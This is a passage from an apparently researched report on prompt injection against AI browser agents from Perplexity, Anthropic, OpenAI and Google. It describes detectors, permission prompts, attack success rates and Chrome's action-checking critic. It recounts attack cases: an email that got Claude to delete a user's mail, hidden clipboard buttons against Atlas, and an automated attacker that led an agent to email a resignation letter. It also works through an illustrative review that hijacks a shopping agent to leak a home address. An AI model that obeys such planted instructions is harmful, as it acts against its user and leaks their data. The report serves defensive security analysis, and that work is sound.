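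Perplexity announced these pauses six weeks after the free release and almost ten months after Operator launched with similar ones. It brought Comet to Android phones on 20 November, as Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) reported.

### The BrowseSafe detector

Later that month, researchers from Perplexity and Purdue University described a model that scans web pages for planted instructions before the agent reads them (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseSafe*). The researchers first mark every tool that can bring outside content to the agent, including web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. When the agent uses one of these tools, the detector examines the raw content rather than a model's summary, which an attacker may already have influenced. To save time, the system cuts long pages into pieces and checks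 them in parallel while the agent plans its next step.

If the detector judges any piece malicious, the system blocks the whole page. With *rᵢ* = 1 for a malicious piece and 0 for a harmless one, the verdict on a page of *n* pieces is

*result* = *r₁* ∨ *r₂* ∨ … ∨ *rₙ*

where ∨ means "or". The agent then receives a notice that explains why the page is missing, without the planted text, so that it can change course and tell the user. This rule is cautious, but an attack spread over several pieces may look harmless in each of them, and the paper leaves that problem to future research.

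The researchers tested the detector on 3,680 artificial pages, of which about half contained an attack. They also put harmless features that resemble attacks into the pages, such as hidden form fields, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging anything unusual. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector caught. The F1 score combines them:

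*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 97.8% | 84.1% | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning setting | 93.5% | 80.1% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 0.855 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 76.0% | 86.6% | 0.810 |
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 98.3% | 22.1% | 0.360 |

Perplexity's BrowseSafe caught 84% of the attacks in the test, missing about 290 of 1,835. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* repeated a company figure of 91% as the detection rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more attacks than BrowseSafe, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. BrowseSafe's main advantage was that it needed less than a second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 seconds or more, far too long to check every page an agent opens.

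Precision would also be much lower outside the test, where attacks are rare. The researchers aimed to have the detector wrongly flag 1% of harmless pages. If one page in 1,000 carried an attack, the detector would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it met, and only about one alarm in 13 would be real. Zhang and colleagues note that allowing 5% or 10% would catch significantly more attacks, but the agent would then keep losing pages it needed.

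The researchers had trained BrowseSafe on 11,039 pages from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage over the other models. They acknowledge that most of those models would do as well or better with the same training. BrowseSafe's F1 score fell to 0.788 when they left certain ways of placing an attack in the page out of the training. Across all the models, attacks hidden in a page's code were easier to detect than attacks written into a visible paragraph, which is a problem for sites where strangers can post.

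BrowseSafe missed 16% of the benchmark's attacks in Perplexity's test, but outside testers soon did better. Researchers at the security firm Lasso got past it 36% of the time within hours, using standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. The two figures don't conflict, because Lasso used different attacks, and Lasso's is probably closer to what a person actively trying to beat the detector would achieve. However, Lasso tested the detector alone, and in Comet an attack that gets past it may still run into a permission prompt.

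BrowseSafe partly meets Brave's first recommendation. It treats all web content as untrusted, but it filters that content rather than separating it from the user's request, so anything that passes the filter reaches the model much as before. It does not cover images, so it does not address Brave's screenshot attack. It was also built to scan what the agent's tools return, whereas the instructions in LayerX's attack arrived in the link itself.

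The April audit fulfils none of the four recommendations, because an audit finds weaknesses and leaves the client to repair them. Trail of Bits' published advice does, however, include the same separation of instructions from outside content. The remaining recommendation is Brave's second, an independent check of each action against the user's request. Zhang and colleagues mention scanning the agent's actions as a layer that a larger system might include, but they did not build or test one. Such a check could catch an agent that was emailing a stranger when the user had asked for a summary, whether the instruction had come from a comment, a picture or a link.

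## Anthropic's Claude for Chrome pilot and its attack figures, August to December 2025

Like Perplexity, Anthropic put its agent inside a browser where the user was already signed in, but it began with only 1,000 people and published how often attacks on the agent worked. It announced the Claude for Chrome pilot on 26 August 2025, six days after Brave published its first attack on Comet. Anthropic reported then that 11.2% of its own test attacks still succeeded. In November it reported a 1.4% attack success rate on a new test, and by 18 December it had opened the extension to every paid plan.

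### What pilot users could let Claude do

The pilot was for subscribers to Max, a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical information. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions to schedule meetings, draft email replies, file expense reports and test website features.

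Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to individual websites, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. OpenAI's Operator, by contrast, could work on financial sites while the user watched. Claude could still access email, and Anthropic's main example of a successful attack took place in an inbox.

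In that example, an email that looked like a message from the user's employer contained a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and a claim that no further confirmation was necessary. Before Anthropic added its new defences, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the defences, it recognised the message as likely phishing and did not delete the emails. If a model decides when to ask the user for confirmation, planted text can target that decision as well as the task, as this email did.

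Pilot users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for far fewer confirmations but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic ran all its attack tests in this mode. Its figures therefore reflect little user oversight, and someone on the default settings would have had an extra chance to stop some of the attacks.

### The August figures

Anthropic tested 123 cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, which was lower than the rate for Anthropic's older computer-use feature. The safeguards included a system prompt (the standing instructions Claude receives before the user's request) with new wording on how to handle sensitive data and actions. Anthropic was also starting to test classifiers, models trained to spot suspicious instructions and unusual requests for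 data. It did not report how much each safeguard contributed. It also described the 23.6% figure inconsistently. The text gave it as the rate without mitigations, but the chart's label implied that earlier mitigations were already on.

The 23.6% rate matches 29 successes in 123 attacks, but no whole number of successes gives 11.2%, since 13 would give 10.6% and 14 would give 11.4%. Anthropic probably ran each case several times or averaged the results in some other way, perhaps by scenario. If it ran every case equally often, it needed at least four runs of each to get a figure that rounds to 11.2%.

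Running the same attacks more times would not have broadened the sample of attacks. If Anthropic had run each case once and seen 14 successes, sampling error alone would have left a plausible range of about 7% to 18% for the underlying rate. Even that range is too narrow, because each scenario supplied about four cases on average and related attacks tend to succeed or fail together. The fall from 23.6% to 11.2% is large enough that it was probably real, but the decimal places mean very little.

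Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including form fields hidden in a page's DOM and instructions in a web address or tab title. The new safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts here either, but the smallest test that could produce 35.7% is five successes in 14. If Anthropic made only 14 attempts, an agent that fell for 19% of such attacks would still resist all of them about one time in 20. Anthropic had also designed some of its mitigations with these attacks in mind, so the 0% is better evidence of protection against known attacks than against unknown ones.

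Anthropic did not name the Claude model it tested, explain who wrote the attacks, define success precisely or report how often the safeguards interfered with harmless tasks. OpenAI had published false-alarm figures for Operator's monitor in January. Anthropic did report that about one in nine test attacks succeeded against the pilot agent. Perplexity had put Comet on sale the month before without publishing a comparable figure.

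### Willison's objection and the case for a small pilot

On the day of the launch, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" in his blog post *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. He had trouble imagining that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Two days earlier he had written that he expected the entire concept of an agentic browser extension to be fatally flawed. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk, which is an objection to site permissions and action confirmations as well as to autonomous mode. But he gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to security, and thought its approach showed more awareness of the risks than any other he had seen.

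Anthropic agreed that the extension was not ready for general release. It justified a pilot by arguing that internal tests cannot reproduce the range of sites people visit, the requests they make and the malicious content they encounter. It expected real use to show which protections worked and supply new attacks for training. It promised to expand access gradually as its safety measures improved, and wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It also argued that browser-using AI was inevitable and that other companies' agents were already appearing. That is a good reason to study defences, but it does not lower the risk to Anthropic's own users.

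In August, Willison and Anthropic mainly disagreed about whether any failure rate above zero could be acceptable. For a pilot with 1,000 users, Anthropic probably had the better case.

The 11.2% attack success rate applied only when Claude encountered an attack, and most pages contain none. Few attackers would design one for an extension with so few users. That protection weakens as the audience grows, because a larger audience is a more attractive target and attackers who fail can try again.

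### The November test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and published a second set of figures in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. This time it used an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines injection techniques already known to work. In the model's system card, a safety report, Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

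The test uses web environments where software inserts untrusted content into pages that Claude later views as text or screenshots. The attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic counts only the attacks that Claude encounters, because different models take different routes through a site. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then judges whether each attack succeeded. Anthropic found that this judge sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never missed a real one, so grading errors should make the attack success rates too high.

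Anthropic published these attack success rates, each based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The 10.7% for Sonnet 4 and August's 11.2% come from different tests, so their closeness is a coincidence. It is sounder to compare rates within the table, which fall from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Changing the model first lowers the rate to 7.6%, and then changing the safeguards lowers it to 1.4%. In that order, the model accounts for a third of the 9.3-point fall and the safeguards for two thirds.

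Changing the safeguards first gives a different split. Sonnet 4's attack success rate drops from 10.7% to 2.0%, which leaves only 0.6 points for the new model. The relative reductions don't depend on the order. Attacks succeeded about 30% less often against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4 under either set of safeguards, and the new safeguards cut the success rate by about 80% on all four models. Anthropic could have had most of the improvement by changing only the safeguards.

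Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist prompt injections. It embeds injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions sound urgent or official. The table does not isolate the effect of this training, because the models it compares also differ in other ways. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 against injections, but it did no better than Sonnet 4 in the table.

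The classifiers work outside the model and scan all untrusted content that enters its context window, the text and images it works from, for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons or menus. When they flag something, Anthropic's software intervenes to steer Claude's behaviour, whereas Perplexity's BrowseSafe withholds the whole page. Anthropic had improved the classifiers, the intervention and the system prompt since August and tested them together, so the 80% cut reflects their combined effect.

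The old safeguards more than halved the success rate on the August cases, but against the adaptive attacker in this table they cut Sonnet 4's rate by only 22% and Opus 4.5's by 5%. Anthropic may have tuned them to the kinds of attack it already had. The new safeguards could have the same weakness, because the adaptive attacker was automated and Anthropic said that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. The 16.7% it later measured with professional testers' attacks is consistent with that.

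### How many tries an attacker needs

For *n* independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This probability exceeds one half when *n* is greater than ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*). At August's 11.2%, the threshold is 5.8, so an attacker would have better than even odds after six tries. At November's 1.4%, it is 49.2, so the attacker would need 50 tries. With 100 tries at 1.4%, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time.

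Independence is usually a poor assumption, though. Suppose 22.4% of attacks work in half of all situations and none work in the other half. The average is still 11.2%, but attacks can succeed in at most half of the situations, however many times the attacker tries. Assuming independence can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the next try.

Several tests of Opus 4.5 show how far off the formula can be. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reproduced results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks from expert testers. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives results for Claude controlling a whole computer. The system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a later version of the browser test, with ten tries in each of 389 scenarios.

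| Test of Opus 4.5 | Success per try | Tries | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Whole computer, with safeguards | 0.32% | 200 | 47% | 14.3% |
| Browser, without safeguards | 5.06% | 10 | 40% | 16.2% |

In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts, so 50 tries is probably too few to give an even chance of success at a rate of 1.4% per try. But repetition still helped a great deal. On the whole-computer test, about one in 300 single tries worked, while repeated tries achieved a seventh of the attacker's goals. Willison pointed out the same pattern in Gray Swan's results, where one attack in 20 worked on the first try and a third of attackers succeeded within ten. He argued that developers should design their applications on the assumption that a motivated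 attacker will eventually trick the model.

Anthropic's November chart does not show in how many environments the attacker succeeded at least once. A rate of 1.4% over 100 attempts means an average of 1.4 successes per environment, if Claude encountered every attempt. Those successes could all have come from a few very weak environments, or the attacker could have succeeded at least once in nearly all of them. For someone deciding whether to give Claude access to their inbox, which of these happened matters more than whether the rate was 1.4% or 2%.

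### Whether the figures governed access

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) gives the date of each expansion. The last column of the table below shows whether Anthropic published a new attack rate for the extension at the same time.

| Date | Who gained access | Some of what Claude could newly do | New attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and navigate | 11.2% |
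| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers in total | Keep working when the user switches tabs | None |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Run scheduled tasks; carry out a whole plan after one approval | 1.4% |
| 18 December | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers | Repeat recorded workflows; read developer logs | None |

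The best evidence that Anthropic based access on its attack figures comes from November, when it wrote that its improvements had "informed our decision" to open the extension to all Max subscribers. The new safeguards had cut the attack rate several times over. But Anthropic had not set a threshold in August that the extension had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rate of 3% or 5% would have delayed the release.

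The September expansions are harder to reconcile with that account. Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold in three weeks and then admitted the rest of the waitlist, without a new attack figure for the browser. On 29 September it also made Sonnet 4.5 the default model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes injection tests on connectors, computer use and command-line tools. In the computer-use test, the closest of these to browsing, Anthropic's defences stopped 82.6% of attacks on both the old model and the new one. The November table likewise shows no gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku 4.5, which became the default in October, did slightly worse than either with the old safeguards. Unless Anthropic introduced some of the new safeguards before November, users who joined in September were about as exposed to attacks as the first 1,000.

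The number of users also affects the total harm. If an attacker reached every user once and the rates in the November table held, there would be about 107 successful attacks among 1,000 users at 10.7%. Among 10,000 users, there would be 1,070 at the same rate and 140 at 1.4%. The expected total would therefore have been higher after the November safeguards than at the start of the pilot, although each user was much safer.

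Every Max subscriber who was on the waitlist at the end of September already had access by November, so the November release added only those who had joined the waitlist later or not at all. The December release probably mattered more because it extended access to all the cheaper plans. Anthropic justified it by citing months of testing. VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* (2025) reports that it also added the feature users had requested most, a link to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The attack figures seem to have influenced one expansion and only preceded or followed the others. Unpublished results may have guided those, but Anthropic did not cite any.

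Anthropic loosened approvals as it widened access. A version of its *Getting Started with Claude in Chrome* from around the end of 2025 describes an "Ask before acting" mode, much like the current manual mode, and an "Act without asking" mode. In the latter, Claude was still supposed to ask before purchases, permanent deletions and password changes, but Anthropic said it could not guarantee this. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* warned that repeated plan approvals could tire users and push them towards "Act without asking".

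Companies got firmer controls than individuals did. Administrators could block sites or restrict Claude to an approved list, and the extension was off by default for Enterprise customers but on for Team customers. By March 2026, Pro subscribers were limited to Haiku 4.5, according to that month's version of Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome*. Haiku 4.5 had the highest attack success rate of the four models with the new safeguards, 2.4%.

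Four days after the December release, Willison described how Claude had used the extension to find a setting in his account with Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. He called the experience very positive, but he remained deeply sceptical of browser agents because of prompt injection and had watched Claude "like a hawk" throughout. Few users are likely to supervise it that closely, and the scheduled tasks Anthropic added in November were meant to run without anyone starting them.

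## OpenAI's Atlas and Google's agent in Chrome, September 2025 to January 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both ran their agents in cloud browsers, away from the logins saved on the user's computer. Both companies then released agents that could use accounts the user was already signed in to. OpenAI released its agent with the Atlas browser on 21 October. Google had announced its agent for Chrome a month earlier but did not release it until 28 January 2026.

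The companies also protected their users differently. OpenAI removed some of the agent's tools, trained the model to ignore planted instructions, and left it to users to sign the agent out or supervise it. Google designed a series of checks around the model, several of them meant to work even after an attacker had fooled the model.

### Atlas and its limits

OpenAI released Atlas to Mac users worldwide, including free users, but offered agent mode only as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. It invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history so that Atlas could replace their existing browser. OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026.

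ChatGPT agent had to open each site in the cloud and wait for the user to log in. In Atlas, the agent could start from a tab the user already had open and continue a half-finished task. It could also use "browser memories", ChatGPT's optional notes about sites the user had visited, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, a user planning a dinner party gives the agent a recipe, and it finds a grocery store, fills a cart and orders the food. An attacker who hijacked the agent during that task might also get into the user's email, because the agent was working in the browser where the user read it.

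OpenAI gave the agent in Atlas fewer tools than ChatGPT agent, which had a restricted terminal for running code. The Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it had no access to other apps or files on the computer. At launch, OpenAI also barred it from using saved passwords, autofill data and ChatGPT's memories of past conversations. Even if the model had failed to notice an attack, these limits would have prevented the download in Guardio's test of Comet and kept the agent from filling in a saved card at the fake Walmart store. They would not have protected an open inbox, because an agent can read and forward mail by clicking and typing.

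The other protections depended on the user. In logged-out mode, the agent ignored existing cookies and could not log in to any account without specific approval, which restored much of the separation of a cloud browser. But the user had to choose that mode, and it did not help with tasks that needed an account. A switch in the address bar let users hide the contents of individual websites from ChatGPT. Users could also write standing instructions for the agent, including when to stop for approval, but these worked only if the model followed them.

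OpenAI also kept watch mode for certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison described trying it on GitHub and an online bank the day after the launch. Both times, the agent carried on after he switched to another application. The trial was quick, and OpenAI's list of sensitive sites may not have included his bank, though a bank was an obvious site to cover. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to," according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*.

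Atlas also left the pages that the agent visited out of the browsing history, so a user who had not watched the agent would have found it harder to check afterwards what it had done.

### What OpenAI said about prompt injection

At the launch, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack and pointed readers to its July system card for ChatGPT agent. Willison's biggest complaint about the launch was the lack of detail on prompt injection. The July card was a poor substitute because its tests were for an agent in a cloud browser, and the same failures could expose much more in the user's own browser.

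OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, gave a fuller account the next day in a post that Willison reproduced. He called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on it. He recommended using logged-in mode only for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. He wrote that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was safer than asking it to review one's emails and do whatever was needed.

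Stuckey also said that OpenAI had prioritized spotting attack campaigns and blocking them quickly. Willison liked this because a company that can monitor all its users may be able to respond after seeing a new attack only a few times. This doesn't protect the first people to encounter the attack. He was less impressed by the guardrails, because in application security "99% is a failing grade" when a motivated attacker can keep looking for the remaining 1%.

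The two also disagreed about what a safe agent would be. Stuckey's long-term goal was for people to trust an agent with their browser as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison replied that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it. An agent faces no such consequences, so trust in it has to rest entirely on its reliability.

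By 23 October, several people had shared successful injections against Atlas on social media, Fortune (2025) reported. In one, the attacker hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons. If the agent clicks such a button, the attacker's text can replace whatever the user had copied, and the user may paste it without looking. Roesner and Kohlbrenner later attacked Atlas too.

In December, OpenAI said it had been searching for such attacks itself, using a language model trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacking model uses that record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so a real attacker would learn less from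 each attempt.

According to OpenAI, the attacking model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that appeared in neither OpenAI's human testing nor outside reports. In response to one new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the new version to all Atlas users. Atlas had been out for about two months by then, and the agent had probably been vulnerable to that class of attack for much of that time.

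OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the retraining. The most useful figure would have been the success rate of attacks the agent had never encountered, because an agent trained against one attacker should get better at resisting that attacker. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before they send an email, but it did not say whether this agent had asked.

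Stuckey had called prompt injection unsolved in October, and in December OpenAI said that it would probably never be fully solved. Outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug", according to the headline of a report by Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI still kept the goal of a trustworthy colleague, which is compatible with its prediction, since careful colleagues sometimes fall for scams too. For the attacks that would still get through, OpenAI again mainly advised users to stay logged out where possible, give narrow instructions and read confirmation requests carefully.

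### Instant Checkout, a purchase without a browser agent

Three weeks before Atlas, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy things in ChatGPT without an agent operating the shop's website. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), a shopper in the United States asked about a product, tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant's own systems in a standard format OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order and took the payment. The payment token, which stood in for the shopper's card, worked only for a specific amount and merchant.

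This gives an attacker far fewer opportunities, because no agent reads the shop's pages during checkout and nobody can use the token at another shop or for a larger sum. A planted instruction might still influence which product ChatGPT recommends, but it could not replace a $20 item with a $900 one after the shopper had confirmed the order.

The drawback was that each merchant had to take part. At launch, shoppers could buy only one item at a time, and only from Etsy sellers in the United States, though OpenAI expected more than a million merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, to follow. In March 2026, Shopify's president said only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The same article cites a report by The Information that people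 were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledged that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts and focused on helping people find products. TechInformed noted that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. Browser agents don't need shops to cooperate in this way, which helps explain why companies kept building them despite the greater risk.

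### Google's announcement and Gemini Agent

On 18 September 2025, Google announced that Chrome would get an agent "in the coming months". *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* (Torres, 2025) listed booking a haircut and ordering the weekly groceries among the tasks it would do. That day, Google also began offering its Gemini assistant in Chrome to desktop users in the United States whose language was set to English. The assistant could answer questions about pages and compare information across tabs, but could not yet click through websites for the user. Google thus let many people use a model that read web pages well before it let the model act on them.

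In November, Google released a separate product, Gemini Agent, in the Gemini app. It could sort an inbox, reorganise a calendar or book a restaurant. The technology news site 9to5Google reported that it drew on what Google had learned from Project Mariner. Like the later version of Mariner, it used a cloud browser. Android Authority reported that it was available first on desktop, to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States.

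Gemini Agent relied heavily on user approval. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the user reviewed a list of planned tasks and confirmed or declined them individually or all at once. The agent was then supposed to ask before it sent messages, changed data, made purchases or submitted forms. It might also hand the browser over to the user to enter passwords and payment details.

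As with ChatGPT agent, logins in the cloud browser could remain active after the task ended. Disconnecting Gmail from Gemini did not necessarily keep the agent out of the user's mail, because it could still open Gmail as a website in the cloud browser. Google also advised against scheduling sensitive tasks, which might run while the user was offline and unable to stop them.

### One shopping task through Chrome's checks

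On 8 December, seven weeks before the release, Google published the security design for its Chrome agent. The design included an independent check of each proposed action against the user's request. Brave's researchers had recommended such a check in August, and Perplexity had not built one.

A shopping request from the launch shows how the parts fit together. In 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), a user with a picture of a party photo booth asks the agent to find supplies on Etsy to recreate it. The agent is to add them to the cart and spend no more than $75. Suppose that an attacker has left a review on one of the listings, with a hidden instruction to find the buyer's home address in their email and pass it on. (The attack is invented for illustration.)

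The main model, which Parker calls the planner, first proposes opening Etsy. Before Chrome goes there, the gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, determines whether the site is relevant to the request.

Google's full design sorts the admitted origins into two sets. Etsy belongs in the read-writable set, *W*, because the agent has to click and type there. If the agent also wanted to consult a guide to party decorations, that site could go in the read-only set, *R*. The planner may receive content from any origin in *R* or *W*, but may act only on those in *W*. Private data can therefore move only in certain directions:

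(*R* ∪ *W*) → *W*

Information from the decorations guide can influence what the agent does on Etsy, but the agent cannot type the user's Etsy details into the guide's comment box. The planner also has access to pages the user has deliberately shared, such as the one with the photo.

When the Etsy page loads, Chrome withholds the contents of any frame from an unrelated origin, such as an advertisement, from the planner. The same measure would prevent leaks between frames like the one in BrowserOS. Roesner and Kohlbrenner explain that an attacker could also trigger that leak with planted text. But the planted review is part of Etsy's own page, which comes from an approved origin, so the origin sets don't block it.

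To deal with the review itself, Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to strongly prefer user and system instructions over text on the page. A classifier also scans every page for prompt injections while the planner works. If it flags the review, Chrome will not carry out actions based on that text. Google acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

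Suppose it misses the review and the planner follows its instructions. The planner proposes to open the user's webmail to find the home address. That origin is not in the set, so a variant of the checking model assesses whether it is relevant. Buying party supplies doesn't require reading mail, so Chrome should refuse. The planner might instead try to use Gmail through a connection between Gemini and the user's Google account. Google says it also separates such tool calls into reading and writing, and checks that they suit the task.

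The attacker may instead seek something the planner already has, such as a detail the user typed into the chat. The planner could leak it by opening a page on the attacker's site with the detail added to the end of the web address. The site's owner would receive the detail as soon as the page was requested, even if the agent typed nothing. Chrome lets the planner open an address it has written itself only if the address is already known and public, which should block an address made up to carry one person's details. Ordinary software applies this fixed rule, so no wording in a review can create an exception.

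That leaves Etsy itself. The planner could propose sending the seller a message that contains the buyer's details. Etsy is in the read-writable set, so neither the origin check nor the rule on addresses applies. The User Alignment Critic is meant to catch this. It is a second model, also built with Gemini, and it works in four steps:

1. The planner finishes choosing an action but does not carry it out.
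2. The critic receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, which is a limited description of what the agent intends to do. It does not receive the page or the review.
3. The critic decides whether the action serves the goal. If it does, Chrome carries it out.
4. If it does not, the critic vetoes the action and tells the planner why, so that the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

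This test should allow the agent to add a garland to the cart but not to send a message containing the buyer's home address. The critic could probably also have helped stop the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration. Emailing the chief executive doesn't fit a request to set up an out-of-office reply, and that is apparent without reading the email that prompted it.

The critic is much weaker against an attack that stays within the task. If the review contains an instruction to choose a poor $70 backdrop, adding it to the cart still matches the request and the budget. The critic cannot see the page, so it cannot detect that a better one costs $15. Stuckey had said that one of the simplest things an attacker might try is to bias an agent's opinion while it shops. In this case, the main protection is that the user can check the cart.

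A second possible weakness is that web content could poison the critic indirectly, since Parker says only that it cannot do so "directly". If the metadata includes any text that the planner wrote, an attacker who controls the planner may be able to pass the critic a misleading description. That would be harder than fooling a model that reads the whole page, but not obviously impossible.

### Where Chrome asks the user

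Chrome involves the user at certain points even when every check has approved the agent's actions. If Etsy requires a login, Chrome asks the user for permission before Google Password Manager signs in, and the model has no direct access to the password. Chrome doesn't ask if the user is already signed in. The user can also let the agent sign in to a site automatically and withdraw that permission later in Chrome's settings.

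When a page redirects the browser to a new origin, as some payment pages do to have a bank verify the shopper, the same checking model vets the move. Chrome also keeps a list of sensitive sites, including those for banking transactions and personal medical information, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before visiting one. Checking the list is another fixed rule, so it does not depend on whether the model recognises a bank.

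The agent is supposed to stop at Etsy's checkout and leave the purchase to the user. 9to5Google reported that Gemini requires the user to press the buy button, or the post button on social media. Google's own wording was more cautious. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before payments, messages and similar actions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission, and makes the user responsible for the result. Google promised less for purchases than for password sign-ins, although mistaken purchases are among the hardest mistakes to undo.

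The same help page lists finalising financial transactions, accepting terms of service and creating accounts as steps at which the agent may hand control of the browser to the user. The agent is meant to ask for confirmation before submitting forms, changing data or scheduling events. A user registering a sports team or filing expenses may have to approve several forms, and may grow careless about checking them.

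### The simpler version that Google released first

Parker acknowledged that Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Google wanted to see how the checks affected real tasks before tightening them, because a gate that wrongly refuses a site keeps the agent from doing the task.

Parker does not explain how the first version treated sites that the agent only needed to read. One possibility is that Chrome added them to the read-writable set. With *r* read-only origins and *w* read-writable ones, the number of routes by which data can pass from one origin to another is

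*w* × (*r* + *w* − 1)

If the agent reads three guides and shops on one site, the full design allows 1 × 3 = 3 routes, all leading to the shop. If all four origins are read-writable, there are 4 × 3 = 12, so a hijacked agent could also carry details from the shop to any of the guides. Losing the read-only restriction is more serious when one of the sites is the user's mail, because the agent could then forward anything from the inbox.

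Alternatively, Chrome may have limited only where the agent could click and type, and not restricted reading at all. The agent would then have fewer places to send data but could pick up more private data, perhaps including frames from unrelated sites. Either way, Chrome's first release lacked part of the protection that made the design distinctive. The critic, the classifier and the confirmations do not depend on the missing set.

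Google may have completed the system since then, but it has not clearly said so. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning its defences based on real use. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reported that Google was extending Chrome's isolation of websites by limiting the agent to origins relevant to its task. Neither mentions a separate read-only set of origins.

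### Auto browse reaches subscribers

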